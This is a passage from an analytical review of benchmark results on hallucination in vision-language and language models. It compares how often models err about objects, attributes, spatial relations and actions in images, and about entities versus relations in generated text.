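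| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 75.7% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 56.7% |

Requiring correct answers to both versions of a question magnifies differences in accuracy. If errors on the two versions were independent, InternVL-3.5-8B's scores on CompreCap would correspond to an accuracy of about 87% on individual object questions and 71% on individual relation questions, a gap of 16 points instead of 25.

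The questions also differ in length. An object question lists up to six objects, while a relation question contains up to three relations, each adding another object. Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they added elements of any kind, but much less for objects than for attributes or relations. The number of things in a question therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

On CompreCap, the 8B InternVL model scores 25 points lower on relations than on objects. The gap is 11 points for the 38B model, and Gemini scores slightly higher on relations. The gap closes because relation scores rise, while object scores stay between 74% and 78% for all four InternVL and Gemini models. Objects may stay equally hard as models improve, but faulty questions could produce the same pattern. If a fifth of the object questions had ambiguous or wrong answers, even a perfect model would score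 about 80%, and better vision would no longer raise the score. This is plausible, because RePOPE found that many of POPE's object labels were ambiguous. The ceiling can't be much below 80%, because the 14B model reached 80.0% on objects after extra training on similar questions.

### Why Gemini has a gap on one set and not the other

Gemini-2.5-Flash scores lower on DOCCI than on CompreCap by 11 points on objects, 13 on attributes and 21 on relations. DOCCI is therefore harder in general, and something else lowers the relation score further. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since Gemini answered 3,000 DOCCI questions in each category.

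Errors in the extracted scene graphs are one possible explanation. Gemini-2.0-Flash inferred the relations from written descriptions, and although Qwen2.5-VL-72B filtered the results and people checked samples, some mistakes probably remain. Wrong labels lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because a model that already fails most questions has fewer correct answers to lose. This fits the scores, as Gemini's relation score drops from 77.8% to 56.7%, while that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B rises from 30.1% to 36.7%.

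The false alternatives may also be easier to rule out on CompreCap, where a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, wrote them. Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote those for DOCCI. In the football example, which comes from CompreCap, "kicking" is by far the most likely thing for a boy to do with a football on a playing field, so a model could choose it without looking at the image. Requiring both versions to be right doesn't prevent this, because "kicking" is the true relation in both. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-3.5 still accepted that the boy was hiding behind the football, so they failed to use even this clue. Gemini may be better at using such clues.

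MSCOCO photographs are also very common in training data, but this should help with objects and attributes as well as relations. Running Gemini on both sets without the images would show how well it scores by guessing what is plausible, and having people check DOCCI's relation labels would show how many are wrong. Without those checks, Gemini's CompreCap score is weak evidence that it reads relations from an image as reliably as it recognises objects, and the 8-point gap on DOCCI is weak evidence that it reads them less reliably.

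### Longer questions

Xiao and colleagues also ran a smaller study in which a yes-or-no question gains detail over seven levels. The right answer is always "no", because exactly one part of each question is false. In their example, the photograph shows a mostly white cat sitting on a chair.

| Level | What the question describes correctly | What it gets wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A wolf instead of a cat | Object |
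| 2 | The cat | Colour of its coat | Attribute |
| 3 | The cat and its coat | Position of its head | Attribute |
| 4 | The cat, its coat and head | Shape of its ears | Attribute |
| 5 | All of the cat's details, and the chair | "Below" the chair instead of "on" it | Relation |
| 6 | All of the cat's details, and that it sits on something | A sofa instead of a chair | Object |
| 7 | All of the above, and the chair | Colour of the chair | Attribute |

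On 320 CompreCap images, InternVL-3.5-14B's accuracy fell from about 80% at level 1 to about 20% at levels 5 to 7. On 1,687 DOCCI images, it fell from about 58% to about 15%. An accuracy of 20% means the model accepted four out of five false descriptions.

These results don't show that relations cause the collapse in accuracy. The first false relation appears at level 5, where the question also contains three correct attributes, and the study has no short question with a false relation for comparison. At level 6, accuracy is about 60 points lower than at level 1, although the false part is an object in both. Some of that difference may be because a sofa is more like a chair than a wolf is like a cat, but the surrounding detail probably causes much of it. Xiao and colleagues note that this study mixes objects, attributes and relations, and they designed the main benchmarks to separate them.

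Models also miss errors about a single thing more often when the question is mainly about something else. For example, the question "What is walking on the rock with shiny surfaces and various shades of blue?" describes the rock wrongly, since the one in the photograph is grey and uneven. The right answer is to point this out. On CompreCap, InternVL-3.5-14B passed 21.8% of question pairs like this, compared with 68.1% when the questions only listed attributes. Gemini-2.5-Flash passed 58.2%, compared with 77.3%.

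### Questions about several images

*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, also CVPR 2026) tests 29 models on 3,484 questions, each about two or more images. The benchmark, MIOH, covers the existence of objects, their number, their attributes and their relative positions. For example, a model may have to say which image contains a dog next to a cat.

Besides easy questions, there are three harder conditions. In the first, the context suggests something false, such as a frying pan in a kitchen that has none. In the second, the objects are small or partly hidden. In the third, there are more images to look through.

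| Condition | GPT-5: existence | attributes | position | Gemini-2.5 Pro: existence | attributes | position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.4% | 65.8% | 88.5% | 83.0% | 62.9% | 80.8% |
| Misleading context | 88.6% | 62.4% | 70.3% | 81.5% | 57.1% | 66.4% |
| Small or hidden objects | 78.4% | 57.0% | 75.5% | 80.7% | 64.3% | 81.4% |
| More images | 55.3% | 45.8% | 34.1% | 56.4% | 47.5% | 37.6% |
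| Average | 78.4% | 57.8% | 67.1% | 75.4% | 57.9% | 66.6% |

On easy questions, both models are almost as good at position as at existence. The gap is also at most three points when objects are hard to see, but it grows to 15–21 points when the context is misleading or there are more images. A test with only easy questions would therefore show almost no difference between objects and spatial relations in GPT-5, even though the difference is large when false answers are tempting.

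The existence and position questions come from different image collections and use different templates, so comparing their scores directly is not entirely fair. The change within each column is more informative. When the context becomes misleading, GPT-5 loses 3 points on existence and 18 on position, and Gemini-2.5 Pro loses 2 and 14. Comparing these drops still assumes that the context is about equally misleading for both kinds of question.

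### Where attributes fall

GPT-4V does best on objects, worse on attributes and worst on relations in FIHA's everyday photographs, and the smaller models show the same order on both FINER sets. One might expect this order, since an attribute claim depends on one object and a relational claim on two. InternVL-3.5-38B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, however, do about as well on attributes as on objects.

Other results do not fit this pattern. In MIOH, 24 of the 29 models score lower on attributes than on position, including GPT-5, whose accuracy on attributes is 65.8% even on easy questions. On QA-VisualGenome, LLaVA-7B scored 64.7% on attributes and 67.6% on relations, and the 13B version scored about 56% on both. Yan and colleagues also tested street scenes with artificial fog, where GPT-4V fell to 11.1% on attributes and 20.4% on relations. Fog might be expected to make attributes harder to judge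 than relations, since it washes out colour before it hides which car is behind which.

The order of difficulty seems to depend on which attributes a test includes and how close the false alternatives are. Telling "hues of red and blue" from "shades of green and yellow", as one FINER question requires, is easier than telling two similar materials apart. Claims about single things therefore vary in difficulty. In MIOH they include existence, which is usually the easiest of the three categories in the table, and attributes, which are usually the hardest. Comparing relations only with objects can make relations look unusually difficult when attributes are just as hard.

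### Do stronger models close the gap?

The FINER scores suggest that larger models do better on relations, but the improvement isn't steady. The 14B InternVL model does slightly worse on relations than the 8B model, and most of the improvement comes between 14B and 38B. Even strong models can still make many more errors about relations than about objects. On MIOH, GPT-5 has nearly closed the gap on easy questions about position but is far from closing it on misleading ones. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, the later GPT-5.2 hallucinated about twice as often on relations as on the existence of objects.

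There is less evidence for the models of late 2026, because the most recent tests don't divide their questions into objects, attributes and relations in a usable way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants. In the strictest score, a model passes a group only if it gives 16 correct answers in a row, four for each variant.

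On this score, GPT-6.2 Astra passes 90.2% of the groups about vision and 90.1% of those about space and position. Claude Fable 5.2 passes 62.4% and 74.3%, respectively. Sixteen of the 18 models do better on space and position than on vision. This doesn't mean that they are better at relations than at objects, because the vision category has no subcategory for whether an object is present. It covers counting, colours, charts, reading text, and following arrows or pointing fingers. The spatial category also includes some questions that have no image.

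Claude Fable 5.2, acting as judge, attributed 31% of the wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% to miscounting objects. The spatial category and the questions about arrows and pointing together make up 28% of the groups, so errors of position are about as common as expected. Counting makes up only 9% of the groups. Causes and categories match only loosely, since a question about a chart can also require following a line, but miscounting still exceeds its expected share by much more than errors of position do.

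Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, report scores for eight models in finer categories. GPT-6 Astra scores 90% on basic recognition, 60% on states and attributes, 60% on actions and interactions, and 80% on semantic relations. Qwen-3.8-Max scores 90%, 60%, 90% and 60%. Except for states and attributes, these scores move in steps of ten points, which implies only ten questions per category, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on recognition and semantic relations is one question. In a larger category, about relative orientation and changes of viewpoint, both models score 56.5%, below their overall scores of 65.6% and 63.9%. They again do much worse on counting, at 27.5% and 22.9%. All these scores are generous, because a question counts as solved if any of three attempts is right.

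Both tests also favour questions that models get wrong, which is a problem for this comparison. Suppose a model fails 5 of 100 object questions and 20 of 100 relation questions. If a test keeps only the failures, the model scores zero on both kinds, and the difference shows only in the number of questions kept, 5 against 20. The actual rules are milder. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a panel failed it at least once, and Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered. But any such rule removes more questions from the easier category and so makes the two kinds look more alike.

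Failures in the newest models can also be very specific. In one group of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. All 18 together gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant but only 11 in 324 attempts at the other three, although Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four followed the same logic and had clear answers.

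## Which relations in images cause the most errors?

Models usually make more errors about where things are than about what people are doing. Left and right are especially hard for many models, partly because the answer can depend on the viewpoint. But the order of difficulty changes with the question format, and some reasoning models do better on left and right than on most other spatial relations.

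### Positions, actions and sizes

MMRel, Nie and colleagues' test of spatial, action and comparative relations, uses photographs from Visual Genome and generated images. GPT-4V proposed many of the relations, and people checked and corrected them. The spatial questions cover only left, right, on (or over) and under, because phrases such as "next to" don't specify the exact arrangement. About half of the claims are false. Nie and colleagues made the false spatial and comparative claims by swapping the two objects, so "the dog is left of the cat" becomes "the cat is left of the dog". For the false action claims, GPT-3.5 wrote plausible alternatives, such as "man bakes cake" for a man eating cake.

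| Model | Spatial | Action | Comparative |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.6% | 65.1% | 56.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 54.1% | 69.9% | 72.2% |
| MiniCPM-V | 52.9% | 76.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 79.7% | 94.8% |

These are accuracies on real photographs, where guessing gives 50%. All five models did worst on spatial relations. GPT-4o accepted at least 97% of true claims of every kind, so nearly all its errors came from accepting false ones. Its accuracy implies that it accepted about 80% of the false claims about position, 39% of those about actions and 7% of those about size.

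General knowledge may explain part of GPT-4o's high score on comparisons. A bus is larger than a dog in almost any photograph, so a model can often answer without using the image. On comparisons in images generated by SDXL, GPT-4o scored 71.0%, lower than its 75.2% on positions in images generated by Dall-E. Nie and colleagues attribute lower scores on generated images to how these images differ from the photographs that models train on. Generated images may also show more objects at unusual sizes.

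Fine-tuning helped most with positions. Nie and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on about 11,000 of their questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy on real photographs rose from 51.3% to 79.7% for positions and from 65.1% to 81.2% for actions, reducing the gap between the two from 14 points to less than two.

*Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides relations into "perceptive" (perceptual) ones, which are positions such as "on" and "behind", and "cognitive" ones, which are mostly actions such as "eating" and "watching". Its test has 21,880 questions about Visual Genome photographs, in three formats. The table gives error rates for four of the twelve models tested.

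| Model | Yes-or-no: perceptual | cognitive | Multiple choice: perceptual | cognitive | Open: perceptual | cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 26.3% | 40.9% | 11.5% | 42.7% | 48.8% |
| MiniCPM | 31.9% | 27.7% | 48.7% | 16.7% | 47.6% | 46.0% |
| LLaVA-13B | 40.7% | 34.2% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 48.9% | 54.5% |
| Yi-VL-34B | 32.8% | 33.8% | 44.2% | 14.9% | 57.7% | 52.7% |

The gap between perceptual and cognitive errors varies widely in Zheng and colleagues' results, although they describe perceptual errors as consistently 10% more common. On multiple-choice questions, all twelve models made more perceptual errors, by 9 to 36 percentage points. On yes-or-no questions, the gap was at most 9 points, and one model made slightly more cognitive errors. On open questions, six of the twelve models made more cognitive errors.

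The multiple-choice gap may be so large because the wrong options are random. A random option such as "parked on" is easy to rule out if a boy is eating a pizza, but "near" is harder to rule out if a cup is on a table, and may even be true. Open questions avoid this problem, but a program has to judge whether the model's wording matches the label, and there are many ways to describe an action. The yes-or-no format probably gives the fairest comparison of the three, and its gap is modest.

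A newer model also made more errors on perceptual relations than on cognitive ones. *When Relations Break*, the study of rotated and noisy images, tested GPT-5.1 on a selection of Reefknot questions and reported error rates of 28.0% on perceptual relations and 19.4% on cognitive ones in yes-or-no questions, and 25.9% and 4.6% in multiple-choice questions.

### Changing only the verb

Actions are easier than positions on these tests, but models still get many wrong. *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI 2026) isolates the action by keeping the object fixed. For a photograph of someone holding a cup, the questions might be "Is someone holding a cup?" and "Is someone washing a cup?". The false verb always names something people could plausibly do with the object. The photographs come from HICO, which has labels for 600 combinations of 117 verbs and 80 kinds of object.

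Their main result is an F1 score of 82% to 88% on objects but only 61% to 74% on verbs, across seven models. They tested two of these, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-1.5-Flash, on only 100 questions. F1 combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of true claims to which it answers "yes". Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On verbs, the models had high recall but low precision because they answered "yes" too readily.

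However, the object questions come from POPE and the verb questions from HICO, so both the photographs and the mix of true and false claims differ. Half of the claims in POPE are true, compared with about a third of the verb claims, and having a smaller share of true claims is enough to lower precision. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B accepted 94% of true verb claims and about 34% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision would be 94/(94 + 34), or 73%. With twice as many false claims, it is 94/(94 + 68), or 58%.

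The last column of the next table recalculates F1 as if half of the verb claims were true. The share of false claims accepted is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report for questions that name the object.

| Model | Recall | Precision | False claims accepted | F1 | F1 if half the claims were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | 97% | 45% | 60% | 61% | 75% |
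| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94% | 58% | 34% | 72% | 82% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 85% | 67% | 21% | 75% | 83% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 87% | 62% | 26% | 73% | 82% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 96% | 47% | 54% | 63% | 77% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97% | 41% | 71% | 58% | 73% |
| InstructBLIP | 87% | 56% | 35% | 68% | 78% |

The corrected scores for verbs range from 73% to 83%, still mostly below the range for objects. But the mix of questions probably accounts for more than half of the uncorrected gap. The same applies to the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 73.8% on verbs and 85.9% on objects before correction.

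Missing labels may account for some of the rest. Wang and colleagues treat a verb as false if HICO doesn't list it for the photograph, so a model's precision falls when it correctly names an unlisted action. For example, someone riding a bicycle is usually also holding it, but the labels might list only riding. *CrossHOI-Bench* (2025) points out that the labels in HICO-DET, a related collection, omit many valid actions, especially in photographs with several people.

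LLaVA-1.5's probabilities also contain more information about verbs than its answers do. Wang and colleagues used its probability of answering "yes" to rank photographs by how likely they were to show a given action. It scored 68.4 on a measure of how well true cases rank above false ones, compared with 60.5 for a CLIP model trained on HICO itself. LLaVA-1.5 can therefore often distinguish more likely actions from less likely ones, but it answers "yes" even when the evidence is weak.

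A bias towards "yes" can't explain errors on multiple-choice questions, where the model picks one of four verbs and must still pick the right one when the options are reordered. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, passed 71.5% of these questions when they named the object and 65.3% when they didn't. The drop suggests that models partly infer the action from the object.

Wang and colleagues also compared rare and common verbs. HICO's verb labels are very uneven, with "hold", "ride", "sit on", "straddle" and "carry" making up half of them. Models tended to reject rare verbs that were true and accept common verbs that were false. Missing labels could explain some of the false acceptances, because common verbs are the most likely to be true but unlisted. Missing labels can't explain why models reject rare verbs that HICO does list.

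### Noisy and rotated images

Noise makes actions harder to recognise. Wang and colleagues added black and white specks to photographs, giving each pixel a 75% chance of being affected. On yes-or-no questions that named only the verb, MiniCPM's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 67.4% and Qwen-VL-Chat's from 79.2% to 66.6%. InstructBLIP lost less than three points.

They then asked about objects in the same photographs and measured how often each model gave the same answer with and without noise, allowing for chance agreement. Answers about verbs changed much more than answers about objects. This is a better comparison than the one between POPE and HICO because it uses the same images for both. But it measures consistency, and a changed answer can be a corrected one, so the result doesn't show how much more accuracy the models lost on verbs than on objects.

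*When Relations Break* tested newer models on rotated and noisy images. The researchers selected questions from MMRel, R-Bench and Reefknot and turned the images 90 degrees clockwise. The table gives accuracy before and after rotation.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRel | 89.8% → 58.8% | 90.9% → 53.3% | 64.0% → 30.5% |
| R-Bench | 80.2% → 78.5% | 76.0% → 48.9% | 79.7% → 72.7% |
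| Reefknot, yes-or-no | 76.6% → 73.0% | 75.4% → 71.7% | 72.3% → 65.2% |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5% → 82.6% | 86.1% → 80.9% | 80.1% → 73.3% |

Five smaller open models lost between 0 and 6 points on R-Bench when the images were turned. DeepSeek-Janus scored exactly the same on upright images and on images turned either way, perhaps because it always gave the same answer.

The drops on MMRel, of 31 to 38 points, are the largest for all three models, but errors of perception may not explain all of the drop. If a dog is to the left of a cat, turning the photograph clockwise puts the dog above the cat. A model that describes the rotated picture literally will reject both "the dog is left of the cat" and "the cat is left of the dog", and so get half of these questions wrong. *When Relations Break* argues that people mentally turn the picture upright, but it gives no human scores on the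 rotated images.

One of its experiments suggests that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. Telling GPT-5.1 how the image had been rotated barely improved its accuracy on Reefknot. When a separate program detected the rotation and turned the image back, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 73.8% for perceptual relations and 95.0% for cognitive ones, almost the same as for the original images. GPT-5.1 can read these relations in an upright picture but has trouble correcting for rotation on its own.

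Noise had smaller effects. The study applied blur, random specks, pixelation and stronger colours to the images. On Reefknot's multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.1 lost 9 to 12 points on perceptual relations and about 3 on cognitive ones. On yes-or-no questions, it lost more on cognitive relations (3 to 6 points) than on perceptual ones (2 to 3). On MMRel it lost 3 to 4 points.

The study also reports losses of 9 to 12 points on R-Bench, but these figures seem to be mistaken, because they are measured from the MMRel baseline of 89.8%. Compared with R-Bench's own baseline of 80.2%, GPT-5.1 lost about two points with stronger colours and scored slightly higher with the other three kinds of noise. The study has no questions about objects, so it can't show whether noise and rotation harm answers about relations more than answers about objects.

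### Left, right and whose viewpoint

A model can often guess which of two things is on top, because a cup on a table is much more common than a table on a cup. Guessing doesn't work for left and right, because a chair is as likely to be on one side of a table as on the other. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-3B also favoured one of the words, answering "left" to 71.0% of the left-right questions, although "left" was correct for only 47.8%.

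Left and right also depend on who is looking. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a scene containing a ball, a car and a woman. The ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to the left of the car from the woman's, and to the right of the car from the car's own. All three descriptions are correct. English speakers usually use the camera's viewpoint if they don't specify one, and most of the nine models tested did too.

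Models still made errors when the question removed the ambiguity by naming a viewpoint. On computer-generated scenes, GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time when the question specified the camera's viewpoint. When it specified the viewpoint of the person or the object, GPT-4o and all the other models scored close to chance (50%). When the question named no viewpoint, models generally did better on left and right than on front and behind.

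People do far better than models on questions about spatial relations. For *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote 5,392 multiple-choice questions about photographs, some from the viewpoint of a person or object in the scene. On a sample of 500, the majority answer of three students was right 98.4% of the time, so the questions were clear enough for people. On the same sample, GPT-4o scored 40.2% and random choice 27.2%.

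| | Viewpoint outside the image | Viewpoint of one of the two things | Left/right | Front/behind | Above/below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 33.7% | 37.1% | 47.5% | 36.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 42.7% | 26.8% | 39.2% | 26.3% | 41.0% |
| Random choice | 30.0% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 27.5% | 31.0% |

Both models did worse when they had to take the viewpoint of something in the image, though guessing also succeeds less often on those questions. Liu and colleagues examined 200 errors by GPT-4o and another model and found that failure to switch viewpoint was the most common cause. The two models did worst on different directions, while people did about equally well on all three.

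*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer example of this failure. Its tests required models to say how a symbol looked to a figure in the scene, for instance whether the figure saw a 6 or a 9. GPT-4o-mini was right 82% of the time when the figure faced roughly the same way as the camera, but only 7% of the time when it faced roughly the opposite way. A score so far below chance suggests that the model kept answering from the camera's viewpoint. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did best when the two viewpoints were similar or nearly opposite, and worse in between.

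Models do not do better from the camera's viewpoint on every test. Shiri, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *An Empirical Analysis on Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models* that models had more difficulty with a pictured person's viewpoint than with the camera's. On *ViewSpatial-Bench* (2025), however, models averaged 33.2% from the camera's viewpoint and 35.7% from a person's. Random choice gives 26.3% on that test, so the models were poor at both and the small difference means little.

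Viewpoint can't explain all errors about left and right, because they also occur when the viewpoint is fixed. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues, 2025) introduces RocketScience, a test that uses new photographs without people and always takes the camera's viewpoint. It consists of pairs of captions, such as "a chair to the left of a table" and "a table to the left of a chair", each with a matching photograph. A model has to choose the matching caption for each photograph and the matching photograph for each caption. It passes a pair only if all four answers are correct, which would happen about 6% of the time with independent guesses.

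| | Left/right | Above/below | Depth | Near/far | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 98% | 95% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 40% | 24% | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason first | 44% | 68% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 87% | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 91% | 89% | 68% | 88% |

GPT-4o scored near chance on questions about left and right, but o4-mini did as well as people. The human scores come from only four people, who each saw one question from each pair, so small differences from those scores mean little.

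Hoehing and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and o4-mini to draw boxes around both objects in the left-right photographs. GPT-4o arranged the boxes correctly 91% to 96% of the time, nearly as often as o4-mini. GPT-4o could evidently find the objects but often failed to work out which was on the left, and reasoning before answering helped. For o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, left and right were the easiest of the five kinds of relation. o4-mini fell furthest behind people on near and far, where it scored 68% and people scored 100%.

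## Are relation errors more common or harder to spot in written text?

Researchers who sort the errors in model-written text find more wrong entities than wrong relations, in one case twenty times as many. This doesn't show that models handle relations better, because texts usually mention more entities than relations, and many of these "entity errors" are false links between real entities. How well models and checking programs recognise each kind of error differs between datasets.

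### What the counts show

The older counts come from news summaries. Pagnoni and colleagues had people check 2,250 model-written summaries of articles from two collections, CNN/DM and XSum, and 60% contained at least one error. The examples below come from an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.

| Type in FRANK | Example of an error | Share |
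|---|---|---|
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | 36% |
| Out of article | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine | 27% |
| Circumstance (such as time or place) | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 | 13% |
| Grammar | A sentence too garbled to mean anything | 12% |
| Predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine | 10% |
| Coreference | "They say", with nobody for "they" to refer to | 10% |
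| Discourse link | Trials came before the sequencing of the virus | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a summary can contain several kinds of error. Predicate and discourse link errors are the closest to wrong relations, and together they are about a third as common as entity errors. XSum summaries have only one sentence, so they can't contain a wrong link between sentences, which lowers the overall share of discourse link errors.

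*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine sets of annotated summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact. It converted the error types in four of these sets to a common scheme that separates errors in noun phrases from errors in predicates (the main verb and words closely tied to it). Among test summaries with a single type of error, 1,033 had a wrong noun phrase and 483 had a wrong predicate. The ratio was about 2 to 1 in each of the two news collections.

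Counts of error types depend heavily on the annotators' rules. Two of the sets in AggreFact cover the same XSum summaries, but Tang and colleagues found very different mixes of error types in them.

Later work looked at chatbot answers. Mishra and colleagues had students mark the errors in answers to 200 questions that call for factual knowledge, and sorted the errors into six types:

| Type in FAVA | Example, about the footballer Lionel Messi | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat-70B |
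|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | A wrong birth date | 42.7% | 55.7% |
| Relation | Messi acquired the club PSG (PSG acquired him) | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Contradictory sentence | Messi never captained Argentina | about 19% | 19.9% |
| Invented | Messi is famous for his "airplane kick" | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| Unverifiable | Messi enjoys singing to his family | 9.6% | 6.3% |

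Entity errors outnumber relation errors by 9 to 1 for ChatGPT and 20 to 1 for Llama. Another breakdown of the annotated data in the same paper gives different shares (28.4% entity, 2% relation and 40.3% unverifiable), but the ratio is still 14 to 1. Some false relational claims fall under other error categories. For example, "Messi never captained Argentina" denies a true relation between a player and a team, but it counts as a contradictory sentence.

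Newer counts show the same pattern. *ZINA* (2025) sorted the errors in models' image descriptions by type. Relation errors made up 8.2% of the total for GPT-4o, 11.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 7.3% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 245 wrong answers by models to Japanese knowledge questions. Many replaced one named entity with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another.

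### From counts to rates

Entity errors are therefore the more numerous kind in text, but a count is not a rate. A text with many names and few relations offers more chances to get a name wrong. Suppose a text mentions n entities for every relation, and entity errors outnumber relation errors by k to 1. Then

relation error rate / entity error rate = n / k.

A triple has two entities and one relation, which gives n = 2. Real sentences often have more entities per relation. "The FDA approved the first vaccine for Ebola in the US in 2019" has one verb and five noun phrases, so n could be as high as 5. Prepositions such as "for" and "in" also express relations, though, and counting them would lower n. The next table applies the formula to the counts above. For FRANK, it counts only predicate errors as relation errors. A ratio above 1 means relations are wrong more often than entities.

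| Count | k | Ratio of rates if n = 2 | Ratio of rates if n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 3.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| AggreFact | 2.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| FAVA, ChatGPT's answers | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| FAVA, Llama2-Chat-70B's answers | 19.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Error counts from summaries don't show whether relation errors or entity errors have the higher rate. Counts from chatbot answers suggest that models get the relation word itself wrong less often than the entities around it.

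In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) split 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short units, such as "March 9, 1941" or "strategic thinking", and labelled each as correct or hallucinated. They then calculated how often each kind of word appeared in a hallucinated unit. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

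| Kind of word | Share of all words | Share that are wrong | Wrong words per 1,000 words of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% | 59 |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% | 57 |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% | 21 |
| Prepositions | 15.1% | 11.7% | 18 |
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% | 16 |

Numbers have the highest error rate of the five but the fewest errors, because biographies contain few numbers. Counting errors would therefore suggest that ChatGPT has three to four times as much trouble with names as with numbers, although its error rate is slightly higher for numbers.

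Prepositions have by far the lowest hallucination rate, partly because of how Yeh and colleagues labelled the text. For example, when one biography falsely states that a man was born in Ramos Mejia, they label "Ramos Mejia" as hallucinated and treat small words such as "he" and "on" as correct. The low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models rarely get relations wrong.

### A wrong name is often a wrong link

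Ramos Mejia is a real town and the man is a real person, so the biography's only error is the relation it claims between them. The summary in which the FDA approves the wrong vaccine also makes a false relational claim, as do many answers that name the wrong prime minister. These typologies classify errors by the words an editor would change, which are usually names.

Annotation rules reinforce this. For *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts check 4,000 Arabic answers from the model Fanar-1-9B. The experts marked 2,419 errors in 1,789 of the answers. They had to mark the shortest piece of text that identified each error, so if an answer linked a battle to the wrong general, they would mark only the general's name.

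The closest match in FAVA to a false entity claim is the "invented" type, in which the thing doesn't exist. This type makes up 14.1% of errors across the three models Mishra and colleagues tested, while entity and relation errors together make up about 52%. Models therefore seem to link real things wrongly more often than they invent things.

The two kinds of claim are also closer in number in this comparison. Connecting 20 things takes at least 19 links, so a text that relates everything it mentions has about as many links as things, or more. Some of FAVA's entity errors are wrong dates or quantities, which are closer to attributes. Suppose half of them are. Links would still be wrong about twice as often as things were invented if there were as many links as things, and about equally often if there were twice as many links. The data therefore suggest a higher error rate for relational claims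 but don't establish one.

The position of errors within a sentence also fits this explanation. Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words of a sentence were wrong, compared with 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six. Sentences in a biography tend to begin with the person the user named and end with whatever the model links to that person. Names of people were wrong only 13.4% of the time, probably because the user had supplied many of them.

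### How well models recognise each kind

Abdaljalil and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that relation errors are harder to recognise. They took correct answers to questions and correct dialogue summaries, in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and had a language model insert one error into each. An entity error replaces a name, a relation error changes how things are related, and a sentence-level error adds an unsupported statement. Two native speakers per language checked the results. Fourteen models then had to identify which of the three types each error was. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

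| English | Entity errors: questions | summaries | Relation errors: questions | summaries | Sentence-level errors: questions | summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 90.1% | 86.7% | 79.0% | 74.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 86.9% | 83.5% | 75.1% | 70.2% | 63.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% | 58.4% | 52.9% | 45.1% |

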